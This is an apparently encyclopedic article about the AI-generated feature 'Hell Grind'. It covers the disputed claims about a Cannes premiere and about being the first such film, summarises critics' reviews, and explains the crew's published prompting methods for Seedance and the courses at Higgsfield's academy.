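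The Wall Street Journal's *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs* (2026), published the day before the premiere, described the film as "debuting at the Cannes Film Festival". Two days later, Indian public broadcaster News On AIR's *New film made entirely using AI premiered at Cannes Film Festival* (2026) repeated the claim. Mashrabov encouraged this reading by writing on LinkedIn that Cannes had for decades been "the room where new cinema gets legitimized", according to Landymore's *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*.

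### What "debuted at Cannes" means

The festival's programmers choose the films in the official selection, and people who say a film was "at Cannes" usually mean that it received this honour. The Marché du Film, a trade market where sellers show films to distributors and other buyers, runs alongside the festival. Companies can also hold their own events in the town during the same fortnight.

A festival spokesperson told Landymore that "Hell Grind" was not in the official selection and that third parties had organised the industry event where Higgsfield presented the film. Higgsfield replied that it had shown the film at the Marché, which it called an "accredited component of the Cannes ecosystem".

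Sources differ on whether the film was part of the Marché, the festival's market. The spokesperson's statement, as Landymore quotes it, does not mention the Marché, but El.kz reports that a festival representative confirmed the film was part of it. Ruimy (2026), in *‘Hell Grind’*, wrote that the film appeared first at a third-party event and later in the market. His version fits the dates best, since the private event was on 16 May and a market screening followed on 21 May. It also fits JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026), in which the film site's editor-in-chief describes attending an invitation-only market screening.

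The director John Washburn objected under Mashrabov's post that the Olympia was not a festival venue. The film could still have had a market screening there, because sellers book those independently, but a market screening is not evidence of quality. Landymore wrote that the Marché has no meaningful selection process and will screen any film whose makers pay enough. Creative Bloq compared Higgsfield to a band that hires the back room of a pub in Glastonbury and then claims to have played "at Glastonbury".

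The film was probably ineligible for competition at the festival. According to Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026), new rules kept out filmmakers who used certain kinds of AI. The market had no such rule, and Doug Liman, who directed "The Bourne Identity", was there looking for a distributor for a thriller with AI-generated lighting and backdrops.

After Cannes, Higgsfield showed the film mostly to invited audiences, and none of the screenings described here tested whether the public would pay to see it. The company advertised a screening in Culver City, California, as the "first North American theatrical release", although the hosts had to approve each guest. It also arranged a private screening in San Francisco, and journalists saw the film in private cinemas in New York and London in June. Tukueva (2026), in *Film created using artificial intelligence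 screened in Bishkek*, reported a closed screening in Kyrgyzstan's capital on 17 June. Российская газета reported that some distributors in Moscow were interested in a cinema release.

### Whether it was the first

In its trailer announcement in The Philippine Herald, Higgsfield called "Hell Grind" the first AI-native feature "produced entirely on Higgsfield". This only means that nobody had made a feature entirely on the company's own platform before, which is easy to believe. No Film School quoted an even narrower claim, that it was the first 90-minute sci-fi heist feature made with Higgsfield. The Culver City invitation made a much broader one, that it was the first full-length film made entirely on any AI video generation platform.

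The broad claim to be first is doubtful. According to Российская газета, a film about Genghis Khan had already played in Russian cinemas, promoted as the first full-length film created by AI. That promotion does not prove that AI generated every shot, so Higgsfield's claim might still hold under a strict definition. The newspaper's critic thought "Hell Grind" far more successful than the earlier film. CentralasianLIGHT more cautiously called "Hell Grind" "one of the world's first".

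Other filmmakers also claimed firsts. 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of the First Commercially Streaming AI-Generated Movies* covers films from the television maker TCL, which claimed a first in streaming. Fountain 0's *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026) announced a drama about the killing of thousands of Iranians during an uprising that January. The film's makers said they had spent two months and less than $2,000 on it, and that it was the first fully AI-generated, live-action feature accepted by a major festival. The festival claim would be false if "Hell Grind" had been in the official selection at Cannes three weeks earlier.

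Another rival, "Critterz", missed its planned Cannes debut. The feature-length cartoon was meant to show off OpenAI's video model. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026), its producers had to look for a new partner after OpenAI shut down Sora, its video tool. Claims to be first continued into the autumn, when Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026) reported on another film, billed as the first AI film in American theatres.

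### The pictures and the action

At least four journalists watched the whole film and published an opinion. They were JoBlo's editor in Cannes, Westfield's reviewer in New York, the technology writer Graham Barlow in London and Susanna Alperina of Российская газета in Moscow. Barlow attended as Higgsfield's guest. (Publicity for later screenings also cited The Wall Street Journal, the BBC and Variety. The Journal's article was a business report, and its only real judgement of the film was that the plot was "campy".)

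Alperina was the most impressed, writing that a viewer could not tell the generated people from living ones. None of the other three agreed. Barlow (2026), in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, said that none of the action ever looked real. Westfield's reviewer called the film visually impressive, somewhere between a video game and an effects-heavy "Planet of the Apes". JoBlo's editor thought it resembled one long video game cutscene, with a constantly jittering frame rate and characters whose eyes gave them away as generated.

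The reviewers also disagreed about the fights. Barlow considered them often the strongest part of the film and enjoyed watching the heroes and villains battle. JoBlo's editor saw little choreography, creativity or weight in them, even though the crew, according to The Wall Street Journal, had told the model in prompts that "mass has real weight" and asked for gravity and inertia.

The film did better on consistency, the technical problem Higgsfield most wanted to solve. JoBlo's editor disliked almost everything else but conceded that the character designs stayed relatively consistent. Barlow had attended an AI film festival a year earlier where the films typically ran about five minutes, and he thought Higgsfield had largely proved that AI could sustain the same characters through a feature-length film.

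The faces also distracted Barlow because he kept trying to place them. Higgsfield had modelled Roco on one of its employees, but the rest of the cast looked to him like mixtures of famous actors, and one seemed a little too much like Naomi Watts. His impression does not show that the crew copied anybody, but it is awkward for a film made with a model that the studios allege was trained on their films.

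### The performances and voices

Westfield's reviewer was moved once, around the middle of the film, when Roco looks at a photograph of Lulu and remembers growing up with her in the orphanage. The sadness seemed genuine, but then the characters in the flashback begin to laugh in eerie unison with their eyes wide open. The reviewer also found the children creepy and noted that in another scene Roco holds a slice of pizza as if he had never seen one.

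Barlow reached much the same conclusion from the dialogue scenes. He thought the action and effects worked, but the moments that should have felt human "still felt synthetic". This is a serious weakness in a film that Higgsfield describes in its invitations as "Fantasy as tragedy. Action as grief."

Both Westfield's reviewer and JoBlo's editor noticed a character whose accent changed to British and back. This is probably the familiar problem of keeping a character consistent, and a reference image doesn't help with voices.

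### The script and the structure

Reviewers were more lenient about the story than the dialogue. Westfield's reviewer found the plot passable, and Barlow said it mostly held together. JoBlo's editor considered it a riff on "Solarbabies", a 1986 film about orphans who skate.

Barlow thought the dialogue was the film's biggest problem, calling it "painfully awkward" and unintentionally funny. His example was a character who responds to his own imminent death with "Cool!" A Black character ends nearly every sentence with "yo" or "dawg", which Barlow thought was American slang reconstructed from the worst stereotypes.

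Both men suspected that the writers had used AI for the dialogue. Barlow said some lines sounded like a chatbot's attempt at movie dialogue. JoBlo's editor guessed that the writers, who are from Kazakhstan, had either generated some of the dialogue with AI or relied heavily on AI translation, and he thought the film would have worked better in their own language. The suspicion is reasonable, since the production diary refers to a "custom screenwriting skill", but a person writing in a second language can produce the same faults, so the dialogue alone doesn't prove that AI was used.

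The reviewers said less about the editing. JoBlo's editor observed that the film falls neatly into segments of about twenty minutes, like the web series Higgsfield had originally planned. Barlow judged that the whole "almost hung together".

### Opinions formed without the whole film

Most people who judged "Hell Grind" online that May had not seen it. On 28 May, Notebookcheck's *"First 95-minute AI movie" with skateboards, demons and plenty of online criticism* reported that the public could watch only the first episode, about 22 minutes long. Users who wanted the second had to register on Higgsfield's site and answer questions about how they planned to use the service, but even then they could only ask to be notified when the episode became available.

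Notebookcheck summarised the early reactions on Reddit and YouTube as mostly negative. Viewers complained of an artificial look, choppy editing, a weak story and a lack of emotional depth, although some admired the consistency of the characters and settings. Critics who saw the whole film made similar complaints about the look. The complaint about emotional depth is less reliable, since the scene that moved Westfield's reviewer comes well after the first 22 minutes.

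Several of the harshest articles are also based on excerpts. Ruimy called the trailer atrocious and cited the first 20 minutes on YouTube. The A.V. Club and John Bleasdale of The New World both dismissed the film after seeing the trailer. Bleasdale had found no credits for it on the film database IMDbPro. He also reported in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* that Ed Potton of The Times, who had sat through the screening, thought the film terrible but still better than "Her Private Hell", the new film by Nicolas Winding Refn.

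Chuck Russell, the film's best-known admirer, had not seen all of it either when he gave his opinion. He had watched early footage before the event on 16 May, where he told Screen Daily that the film had the first AI characters he had found "charming". He knows effects films well, having made "The Mask" when computer-generated imagery was new and many people distrusted it. But he had a business partnership with Higgsfield, and Creative Bloq reported that he had announced two AI features with the company.

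Russell admired "Hell Grind" but plans to work differently. He told Screen Daily that his company would combine live actors with generated worlds, and that AI "will run away with your story" without discipline. JoBlo's editor, who criticized the film, left the screening less convinced by fully generated features than before, but he too thought something interesting might come of real actors and crews using AI tools.

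### Whether a better film would answer the critics

The makers' strongest argument was about access. Zholdaskali compared AI video to the laptop, which let musicians record without a studio and, he said, "gave us Billie Eilish". Barlow was sympathetic, and expected that a filmmaker frustrated by gatekeeping would soon use these tools to make something people want to watch. On that view, the faults of "Hell Grind" matter little, because the film only had to show that the method works.

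Bleasdale accepted part of this, saying that pioneering films can be bad. He called the Lumière brothers' film of a train arriving at a station dull and "The Jazz Singer", the first talkie, rotten. But he objected that art is communication between people about being human, so AI films would still be a shortcut even if they improved. He also argued that Higgsfield had a valuation to support and needed the film only to be cheap and good enough.

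More believable people and better dialogue would resolve most of Barlow's complaints and many of JoBlo's, but not Bleasdale's. But his argument is harder to apply to a film with human writers, directors and editors, unless he thinks their choices stop counting once a model produces the pictures.

### Del Toro's remark and the mood in Cannes

Guillermo del Toro said "Fuck AI" at the microphone in the Debussy theatre after a screening of the restored "Pan's Labyrinth", and the audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to *当戛纳大骂AI之际，中国影视公司正在驯化这个洪水猛兽* (影视风向标, 2026). Thierry Frémaux, the festival's artistic director, called the remark the first political statement of that year's Cannes. Neither 影视风向标 nor Landymore, who also reported it, presents it as a response to "Hell Grind".

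Elsewhere in Cannes the industry was more receptive. 影视风向标, whose column favours the technology, reported that the Chinese director Jia Zhangke and the head of Luc Besson's studio attended a summit that ByteDance's cloud business held about Seedance 2.0. The Wall Street Journal found attendees moving from existential fear towards "cautious acceptance". Demi Moore, a member of the festival jury, said that fighting AI was a battle "we will lose". Tilda Swinton disagreed and said that humans make cinema and AI "doesn't have a chance".

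Much of the acceptance was for AI as an aid to filmmakers. In TheWrap's *Cannes Day 7*, Scott Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Flawless, said everyone was already using "assistive AI", which he called safe. His company sells such tools, but the industry's rules made a similar distinction. The American film academy had recently clarified that generative AI could not win Oscars for acting or writing. In June the actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved contract language that pushes producers to bargain over synthetic performers. "Hell Grind" used no actors, even for the voices, and was an example of what the union feared.

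## The prompts and methods published in August 2026

In early August 2026 Higgsfield published the material behind the consistency of "Hell Grind", which even JoBlo's editor had conceded. The release consisted of the 115,451 files on the film's project page, a production guide and three skills for language models. On 8 August 爱范儿 wrote that the film had been widely discussed on social media for two days, so the company probably opened the page around the 6th. Higgsfield later listed "Hell Grind" on its home page among eight of its own productions whose prompts and assets visitors could view.

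The files contain the prompts the crew used and the pictures they supplied, so they are good evidence of what the crew did. 爱范儿 noticed that many of the prompts are in Chinese, perhaps because Seedance is a Chinese model. The guide, which 爱范儿 calls an internal handbook, gives the crew's reasons, which come from a few months' experience with one model. Neither 爱范儿's account nor Higgsfield's own lessons gives figures for how much any single rule helped.

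In TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’ Wants to Teach You How*, Higgsfield co-founder Mahi de Silva said the release was meant to close the gap between impressive demos and practical use. (TheWrap calls him chief executive, the title that Sacra gave Mashrabov.) He complained that other AI companies had shown Hollywood studios a demo, asked for a $100 million commitment and then "completely overpromised and underdelivered". His complaint is a good argument for publishing failures as well as finished shots. 爱范儿 doesn't break down the 115,451 files, but most of them must be preparatory or discarded material, because a 95-minute film has nowhere near that many shots.

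The text of a similar skill, *CINEDANCE V4*, is also public. It instructs a language model to turn a plain description of a scene into a prompt for Seedance 2.0. It names no author and doesn't mention the film, so it may not be one of the three that Higgsfield released. But it arranges a prompt in almost the same order that 爱范儿 gives for "Hell Grind". It also shares some unusual camera measurements with Higgsfield's *How to make a cinematic AI short film with Seedance 4K* (2026), including a camera 0.5 to 0.8 metres from the subject. It probably comes from the same team or from somebody who copied that team's methods.

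### Keeping a character the same

A video model generates each clip from scratch, so the crew separated what changes during the story from what has to stay fixed. A character may pick up a weapon in only one shot, but his face, walk and accent have to stay the same throughout the film. The crew stored these permanent features in assets.

Each main character had a fixed written description and three pictures: a close-up of the face, a full-length front view and a full-length back view. The crew removed the head from the full-length front view because, according to 爱范儿, the model might otherwise copy that picture's small, blurred face when generating a wide shot.

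A head is about a seventh of a standing person's height. In a picture 1,080 pixels high, a full-length figure therefore has a head about 140 pixels tall, while the head in a chest-up portrait can easily be 500 pixels tall. The portrait has more than ten times as many pixels for the same face. If the model is given both faces, it receives a good likeness and a bad one, with nothing to indicate which is correct.

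Higgsfield's *The AI Filmmaking Pipeline*, a lesson on making these pictures, crops the head out of both full-length views. Its sample prompt specifies a back view that shows how the hair falls, but the crop removes that detail, a drawback the lesson doesn't discuss. 爱范儿 mentions this crop only for the front view. For a character with distinctive hair who often walks away from the camera, keeping the back of the head seems the better choice.

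The lesson also combines the portrait and the two full-length views in one character sheet, with the portrait taking up 25 to 30 per cent of it. Seedance 2.0 has a limit of nine pictures, and three separate pictures for each of the film's four heroes would come to twelve. With one sheet per character, the heroes take up four places, leaving five for other pictures, such as those of the room.

The crew deliberately kept the pictures plain, with grey backgrounds, flat light, visible skin pores, and no film grain or dramatic shadows, because a character sheet only has to establish who somebody is. The look of the film comes from the individual scene. According to Higgsfield, an orange light on the edge of a figure in the sheet, for example, reappears in every clip, whatever the lighting of the scene. Higgsfield also warns that a white background can wash out the location and that a black one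 hides detail.

Several other rules in the lesson deal with faces that look artificial:

- The eyes need a readable colour and a small reflection of light.
- The two halves of the face should differ slightly, because perfect symmetry looks synthetic.
- The portrait should be turned a little to one side, which gives the model more information about the shape of the head.
- The sheet shouldn't resemble a video game character, because Seedance then tends to animate the person like one.

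Higgsfield's advice on repairing a bad sheet appears contradictory. In the July guide, Higgsfield tells readers to regenerate a still that looks wrong before animating it. In the lesson, it tells them never to regenerate the whole sheet and to repair only the faulty area in Photoshop. The two can be reconciled if the July advice means starting again from the prompt, because the lesson addresses the practice of repeatedly feeding a finished sheet back into an image model, which adds a little dirt to the background each time and gradually changes the face.

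The lesson also covers what each image model was good for. Higgsfield recommends Soul Cinema for generating people, with Seedream 4.5 as an alternative, and restricts Nano Banana Pro to editing. It uses GPT Image 2 for creatures and small additions, because that model makes human skin look too sharp. This use fits a film with many demons, and may be the "character work" mentioned in the production diary.

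#### Voices and habits

The crew also used a written description to keep a character's voice consistent, copying it word for word into the prompt for every shot. Without it, the model could generate a different voice for each clip. 爱范儿's example describes a low, hoarse baritone who speaks slowly in a London street accent, always sounds calmly threatening and never raises his voice.

This method did not work perfectly. Two reviewers noticed a character whose accent changed to British and back. A written description fits many voices, just as "a thin man with a scar" fits many faces. Seedance 2.0 also accepts audio clips as references, which could specify a voice much more precisely, but 爱范儿 describes only the written method.

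Another fixed paragraph covered the character's behaviour, including his walking rhythm, what he does with his hands, and how he hides stress. The crew adapted these habits to the situation. If an anxious character who usually paces has to sit down, he rocks, taps his fingers and makes sudden, quick gestures. These details give the model specific behaviour to show and keep the acting recognisable when the pose changes.

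#### A separate asset for every condition

Characters in an action film get wet, bleed and change clothes. According to 爱范儿, video models easily mix these conditions up. If the reference image shows a man in a clean, dry jacket but the prompt describes him as soaked and bleeding, the two contradict each other.

The crew avoided this by making an asset for each condition. They used @roco for the ordinary Roco, @roco_wet for Roco in the rain and @roco_blood for Roco after an injury. He also transforms when he uses his powers, and each stage had its own asset. Higgsfield recommends generating different outfits from the original character sheet, which helps keep the face the same between versions.

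The crew treated places and objects the same way. A location by day, at night and in the rain counted as three places. One important prop had an intact version for display, a bloodstained one for an open palm and another for when a character hides it in his fist. But the crew could put a crowd of twenty background figures into a single asset.

The drawback is the amount of preparation. Four characters with five conditions each require twenty character assets, and someone has to choose the right one for every shot. That work makes sense for a feature, where an asset may appear in dozens of clips, but most of it would be wasted on a one-minute film in which nobody changes clothes.

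### Keeping a place the same

A video model has no fixed layout of the room to refer to, so when the camera angle changes, the door, furniture and light may all move, and two people who were talking may swap sides.

Film crews normally keep two people from switching sides of the frame between shots by imagining a line between them and keeping the camera on one side of it. In "Hell Grind" the crew had to put this rule in the prompt, together with a written floor plan of the set.

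爱范儿 gives a plan for a training room. A round mat lies in the centre. The door is in the far wall, at screen left, eight metres from the mat. Five broken dummies lie at screen right, and a bench stands two metres from the mat. The camera stays on one side of the line. The plan contains only things that never move, with no people or events, and the crew copied it word for word into every shot of the scene. Even a paraphrase with the same meaning might produce a slightly different room.

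The crew used "screen left" because "to the left of Roco" changes meaning when Roco turns around. But "screen left" refers to the same side of the room only while the camera faces roughly the same way. If the camera filmed the training room from the opposite wall, the door would be on the right. The floor plan therefore works only together with the restriction on the camera. For important subjects, *CINEDANCE V4* requires both a position on the screen and a position in the room, which would be safer for a film with many reverse angles.

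Placing a character next to an object leaves fewer positions for the model to choose from. "A character stands in the room" allows thousands of positions, while "a character stands by the lamp, facing the door" specifies where he is and which way he is turned. *CINEDANCE V4* is stricter and replaces words such as "near" and "beside" with details such as "within 1 meter" or a hand on the door handle. It also treats body direction and eye direction separately, because a man can face the door and look at the floor.

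For reference images of places, the crew preferred a three-quarter view, taken at an angle to the walls. This view includes a corner and parts of two walls, which gives the model more information about the room when the camera moves. A straight-on view shows little of the room's depth, though it may be prettier.

A location picture can also fix the viewpoint by accident, as it did in Lu and colleagues' test. *CINEDANCE V4* therefore requires the language model to take the layout, materials and landmarks from the picture, but not the framing.

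#### The opening second

Each scene begins with a wide shot of about one second. The characters are in their places but say nothing important and do nothing complicated. 爱范儿 describes this as letting the AI get its bearings before the scene starts.

This is a useful way to remember the rule, but the model generates the whole clip at once. The rule more likely works because a clear view of the room at the start helps keep the furniture in the same place a few seconds later. The opening second costs money and takes up about 7 per cent of a 15-second clip, but the editor can cut it afterwards.

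The crew also put the end of the previous line of dialogue in the first second, so that the character finishes one sentence before starting the next. This helped the lip movements, tone and reactions match across the cut, and made up for the model's lack of memory between clips.

### The parts of a shot prompt

According to 爱范儿, the prompt for a single clip could be three or four thousand characters long. If those are Chinese characters, an English version would be around 2,000 words or more.

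The prompts follow a fixed order. In the table, the contents come from 爱范儿, and the faults come from both 爱范儿 and *CINEDANCE V4*.

| Part of the prompt | What the writer specifies | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many are present, with a ban on duplicates | Extra people or two copies of one character |
| References | The asset for each character and place | The wrong face, clothes or room |
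| Floor plan | The permanent layout of the set | Doors and furniture move |
| First frame | Where everyone stands at the start | The shot opens on an empty room |
| Camera | Length of the shot, lens and movement | The view drifts between wide and close |
| Action | One event every few seconds | People hesitate, jump to a new position or freeze |
| Physics | Weight, contact and inertia | People and objects float |
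| Light | A single source and the direction of the shadows | Flat light from the front |
| Sound | Dialogue, effects and background noise | Speech at the wrong time or from the wrong person |
| Behaviour | Each character's habits and physical state | Exaggerated, generic acting |
| Final checks | Numbers and positions that must not change | Details change during the shot |

*CINEDANCE V4* uses nearly the same sequence but puts the positions before the camera style, so that descriptions of the film's look don't obscure them. It also requires each prompt to be complete in itself, without phrases such as "same as before". The language model must remove any character who isn't in the shot, since a leftover name can make that person appear.

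爱范儿 presents the long prompts as a reply to people who assume that AI films require no effort. The prompts show that a single sentence was not enough, but their length is a poor measure of human work, because in the method Higgsfield describes, a person explains the moment in ordinary language and Claude writes the full prompt. *CINEDANCE V4* does the same job. The filmmaker still has to decide what should happen and recognise when the result is wrong, but doesn't have to type out the rules on gravity for each shot.

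The published accounts also differ on how much to describe. 爱范儿 reports that the crew copied a fixed description of each character's appearance into the shot prompts. *CINEDANCE V4* permits only the details that matter for the shot, such as an age, a bandaged shoulder or a pipe in the left hand, and leaves the face to the reference image. The shorter description seems safer when the reference image is good, because extra words about a nose or chin could contradict it. Higgsfield similarly advises improving the reference sheet before lengthening the prompt when a face changes between scenes.

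#### Describing the lens

The camera section of *CINEDANCE V4* has the clearest example of adapting film vocabulary to a model. It describes a lens by its angle of view, the distance to the subject and the visible effect, rather than by focal length in millimetres as photographers usually do, because Seedance reportedly responds better to a description of the result.

The conversion is simple. For a lens of focal length f and a picture area with diagonal d, the diagonal angle of view is:

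θ = 2 arctan(d / 2f)

With d = 43.3 mm, the diagonal of a traditional 35 mm photograph, a 50 mm lens gives an angle of 47 degrees. The other main angles in *CINEDANCE V4* are 107, 84, 29, 18 and 8 degrees, which correspond closely to standard lenses of 16, 24, 85, 135 and 300 mm.

Camera distance is just as important. An 84-degree lens at 1.25 metres takes in a little over two metres from corner to corner, and a 29-degree lens at five metres takes in about two and a half. A person would be nearly the same size in both pictures, but in the first, more of the room is visible around him and the hand nearest the camera looks large. In the second, the background seems closer and is blurred. A prompt that only asks for a "close shot" doesn't specify which of these pictures the model should produce.

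Higgsfield's own material does not always follow this advice. 爱范儿 reports that the crew specified focal length, and the sample prompt for character sheets specifies the look of an 85 mm lens.

爱范儿 also suggests practising the structure in reverse. The learner picks a clip of 30 seconds to two minutes from any film and writes down only what the picture shows: the people and their condition, the layout of the room, the camera, and each action with its time. The learner has to describe emotions as physical details, such as which muscle tightens first. The exercise uses no credits, and it would also teach a beginner a lot about ordinary filmmaking.

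### Twelve seconds in the training room

爱范儿 explains how the crew divided a shot into time slots, using the training room scene in which two people walk in on the hero practising.

| Time | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 seconds | The room stays as it was. One damaged dummy is still swaying. | Establish the room |
| 1–4 seconds | The door opens. Two people enter and stop where the mat begins. | Bring in the visitors |
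| 4–8 seconds | The hero's eyes find them before his head turns. He is breathing hard, and his jaw tightens once. | Show that he has noticed them |
| 8–12 seconds | He says his line. All three smiles falter, and nobody moves closer. | Show the effect of the line |

To complete the prompt, the writer would add the other parts around this timetable. The writer would first specify three people with no duplicates and give an asset for each. The hero's asset should match his condition at this point in the story. The floor plan, starting positions and camera would come next, followed by the timetable and the instructions for weight, light and sound.

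Each slot has one main event. The four seconds in which the hero notices the visitors contain several movements, but they all belong to the same reaction. 爱范儿 reports that the crew tried to keep each slot in the timetable to two or three sentences. A model can use thousands of characters of general rules, but if somebody in the shot has to open a door, turn, speak, throw a punch and change expression within the same second, that person tends to hesitate, jump across the room or stop.

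The example also allows too little time for the action, which is an easy mistake to make. The floor plan puts the door eight metres from the mat, and the visitors have three seconds to open it and cover that distance. Walking that far at a normal pace would take almost six seconds, so the model would have to make them run, shrink the room or skip part of the journey. 爱范儿 describes its timetable as approximate, so the crew's real prompt may have avoided this mistake. *CINEDANCE V4* includes a check for whether the action can physically happen in the available time.

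The crew started shots of difficult actions partway through the action. If a character smashed through a door, his fist was already moving and the wood was already cracking in the first frame. Walking up to the door and raising his arm belonged in another shot. Otherwise the preparation might take up most of the clip, leaving no convincing impact. 爱范儿 compares this to drawing a comic, where each panel has one important action.

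#### Emotion as movement

Prompts such as "he is very sad" or "he is furious" usually produced broad, shallow expressions. The crew had better results when they described what the body was doing. For example, a jaw tightens and relaxes twice, blood runs from the nose to the lip and the character doesn't wipe it away, or he looks at the broken pieces on the floor before he looks at the door.

The prompts also included what the character was thinking. In examples apparently from the training-room scene, the hero wants to land one more blow before anyone comes in, hides that he is losing control of his arm, and forces a smile as the door opens. According to 爱范儿, these unspoken intentions affected the breathing, eyes and rhythm of the performance.

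*CINEDANCE V4* is more cautious and advises against describing psychology that doesn't appear as visible behaviour. The forced smile would meet that standard, but the wish to land another blow would not, unless the writer also described the raised fist. Pairing each intention with a movement would satisfy both approaches and make it easier to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

Still moments also needed detail. If the prompt told everybody to stay still, the picture could freeze. The crew instead described a person straining to stay still while out of breath, and added a tiny event every second or two, such as a finger tapping or the nostrils moving.

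The reviews suggest that these rules only partly solved the problem. The training-room timetable could repeat the eerie unison that Westfield's reviewer noticed in the flashback, because three smiles falter together in it. Real people would react at slightly different times, and a writer could give each character a separate cue. It is unclear whether a similar instruction caused the unison in the flashback, but readers could check that scene's prompt in the project files.

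#### Dialogue

A badly written prompt could also produce unwanted speech. The crew put every spoken line in quotation marks in the sound section. Characters could say only the quoted words, and anyone without a line had to stay silent.

*CINEDANCE V4* adds that a silent character's lips must not move and that nobody should improvise. When a line needs a pause around it, the prompt specifies at least one second of silence on each side. In the last slot of the training-room scene, this would leave the hero about two seconds, enough for roughly five words in English. A longer line would need a longer slot or its own shot.

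These rules can control who speaks and when, but they can't improve a bad line.

### Revising a shot that fails

The crew worked scene by scene and changed one line of a prompt at a time, because if they had changed the lens, lighting and action together, they would not have known which change mattered. They recorded each version, the change and the result so that they could reuse what had produced a good shot.

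A fair comparison requires changing only one line, but chance can still affect the result. Suppose the old prompt succeeds one time in ten and the new one two times in ten. If the crew ran each version once, both would fail 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and the crew would learn almost nothing about the improvement. They would need several runs of each version, or the same seed for both.

When a shot had failed 10 to 15 times, the crew assumed that the wording was probably not the problem. They then simplified the shot instead of adding more restrictions, which often made the results more confused. They could split the shot in two, remove an action, shorten a character's movement or change the camera position.

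The limit is reasonable for an ordinary shot. If a prompt gives a usable clip one time in five, the chance of 15 failures in a row is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 per cent, so that many failures strongly suggest something is wrong. If the prompt works one time in ten, the chance is about 21 per cent. For a difficult battle, the crew would therefore sometimes have given up on a prompt that only needed more attempts, but they would also have stopped paying for many that would never work.

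The rule allows more than 15 attempts at a shot in total, because each simplified version can have its own attempts. This is one way the crew could have followed the rule and still averaged about 64 generations per finished shot in the opening.

A related rule in *CINEDANCE V4* is to describe the desired result first and add a prohibition only for a fault that is likely to occur. For example, "Faces remain in deep shadow; no flat front light" describes the intended lighting before excluding a likely fault, whereas a long list of banned effects at the end of the prompt mostly specifies what to leave out.

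### Which rules newer models may replace

The crew developed these rules for Seedance 2.0. Seedance 2.5 and Cinema Studio 4.0, which allow 30-second clips and 50 references, may make some of them unnecessary. The descriptions of the newer controls come from Higgsfield, which sells access to both, and contain little information about how well the controls work in a long film.

Longer clips reduce the need to join scenes together. The whole training-room scene would fit into one 30-second generation with time left for a reply, so the crew would less often need to repeat the end of a line at the start of the next clip. Higgsfield says Cinema Studio 4.0 can also extend an existing clip forwards or backwards. But a feature film made entirely of 30-second clips would still have many joins, and the floor plan and fixed descriptions would have to stay the same across each one. A longer clip also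 gives the writer more time slots to fill.

With more references available, everything no longer has to fit on one sheet. Higgsfield's *Meet Cinema Studio 4.0* (2026) presents the 50 pictures as a way to lock a face, a product or a style. A filmmaker could supply a separate portrait, several views of the costume and every corner of the room. But the rule about removing heads may become more important, because every additional full-length picture can add another small, inaccurate face. Wet and injured versions of a character would still need to be kept separate.

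Editing has probably changed the most. Higgsfield explains that Seedance 2.0 had to regenerate a whole clip even if a face was wrong in only one frame. Seedance 2.5 can correct a face or object separately, so a single bad face no longer has to count as a failed attempt. It can also replace one shot in a sequence without changing the others. Simplifying the shot is still good advice if the hero walks through a table or the visitors arrive too late, because these mistakes affect the movement of the entire shot.

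Menus can replace some of the written instructions. Higgsfield's prompting guide, *Seedance 2.5*, lists settings for the lens, the angle of the light and the physics of the world. These settings save typing and make the same choice easier to repeat. The prompt must still specify who holds the pipe and which way he is looking, so written instructions about people and positions will probably be needed for longer than those about style.

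The new emotion control is harder to assess. Higgsfield describes a setting that moves a performance from calm to dread, which is close to the kind of instruction the "Hell Grind" crew had learned to avoid. The setting also changes the framing and colour temperature. That could be convenient for a single dramatic clip, but in a conversation made from several clips, the light might change each time a character became more frightened. A filmmaker who needs consistency may still prefer to describe the physical expression, such as the position of the jaw.

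Higgsfield has added Intone, a voice tool that combines a character, a location and up to 30 seconds of recorded or generated speech at a time. The company says it keeps a voice the same from scene to scene. If it does, filmmakers could use a recording of a character's voice instead of copying a paragraph describing, for example, a hoarse baritone into every prompt.

A 3D model of the room may also replace the written floor plan, like the rough Blender sets for the film's first episode. Higgsfield's later tool 3D Jutsu turns a prompt or picture into a 3D scene where the user can move characters and place cameras before generating video. In such a scene, the door stays eight metres from the mat when the camera turns round, and the user can see how far the visitors have to walk.

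## What the academy teaches, July to November 2026

Higgsfield was teaching these methods before it published the files. Its academy was open by 20 July, and the redesign that followed probably explains why TheWrap dated the launch to August.

### The July courses

According to La Prensa Libre, the academy had two courses in July. "Getting Started with Cinema Studio" was for people who had never used the software. It had 12 lessons, lasted about 27 minutes and came with eight free generations for practice. The longer course, "The AI Filmmaking Pipeline", had 22 lessons, lasted about 58 minutes and came with more than 50 free generations.

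The opening of "Hell Grind" took about 64 generations per finished shot, so fifty generations would not have covered an average shot at the crew's rate. They were enough for a student to reject a weak result and try again, which is how Higgsfield suggested using them.

The filmmaking course had three sections, covering setting up a project, choosing models, making assets, testing in Seedance and recognising bad images. Each section ended with a test, and the pass mark was 80 per cent.

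Students also had to complete practical tasks in Cinema Studio, and the software marked a task as done only after it registered the action. This checks practical skill better than a quiz does, but it can't measure quality. For example, a student told to save a character as an Element would complete the task even if the character's face was badly drawn.

At the end, students made a scene for their own film in five steps, from the project folders to a finished Seedance shot. Those who completed it received a certificate that they could put on LinkedIn and that anyone could verify.

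From the second lesson onward, the course on Higgsfield's product also required Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude carry out tasks on a user's computer.

Higgsfield called the course "opinionated" and told students they could disagree with a rule once they could explain why it existed. This is a sensible way to teach methods that may soon go out of date, because a student who knows that the large portrait on a character sheet gives the model a sharper image of the face can decide whether a newer model still needs it.

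In July the certificate was also required to apply for the Higgsfield Filmmaker Grant, which offered 100,000 credits and two weeks of live training, according to La Prensa Libre. Applicants then published a showreel, made with any tool they liked, and a statement of why they wanted the grant. Higgsfield's creative team used these, rather than the certificate, to judge applicants' talent.

Higgsfield later reduced the grant process to three steps, which include neither an application nor the certificate. Creators make something on the platform, publish it as an open project, and receive credits if the team selects it.

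### The redesign and the film courses

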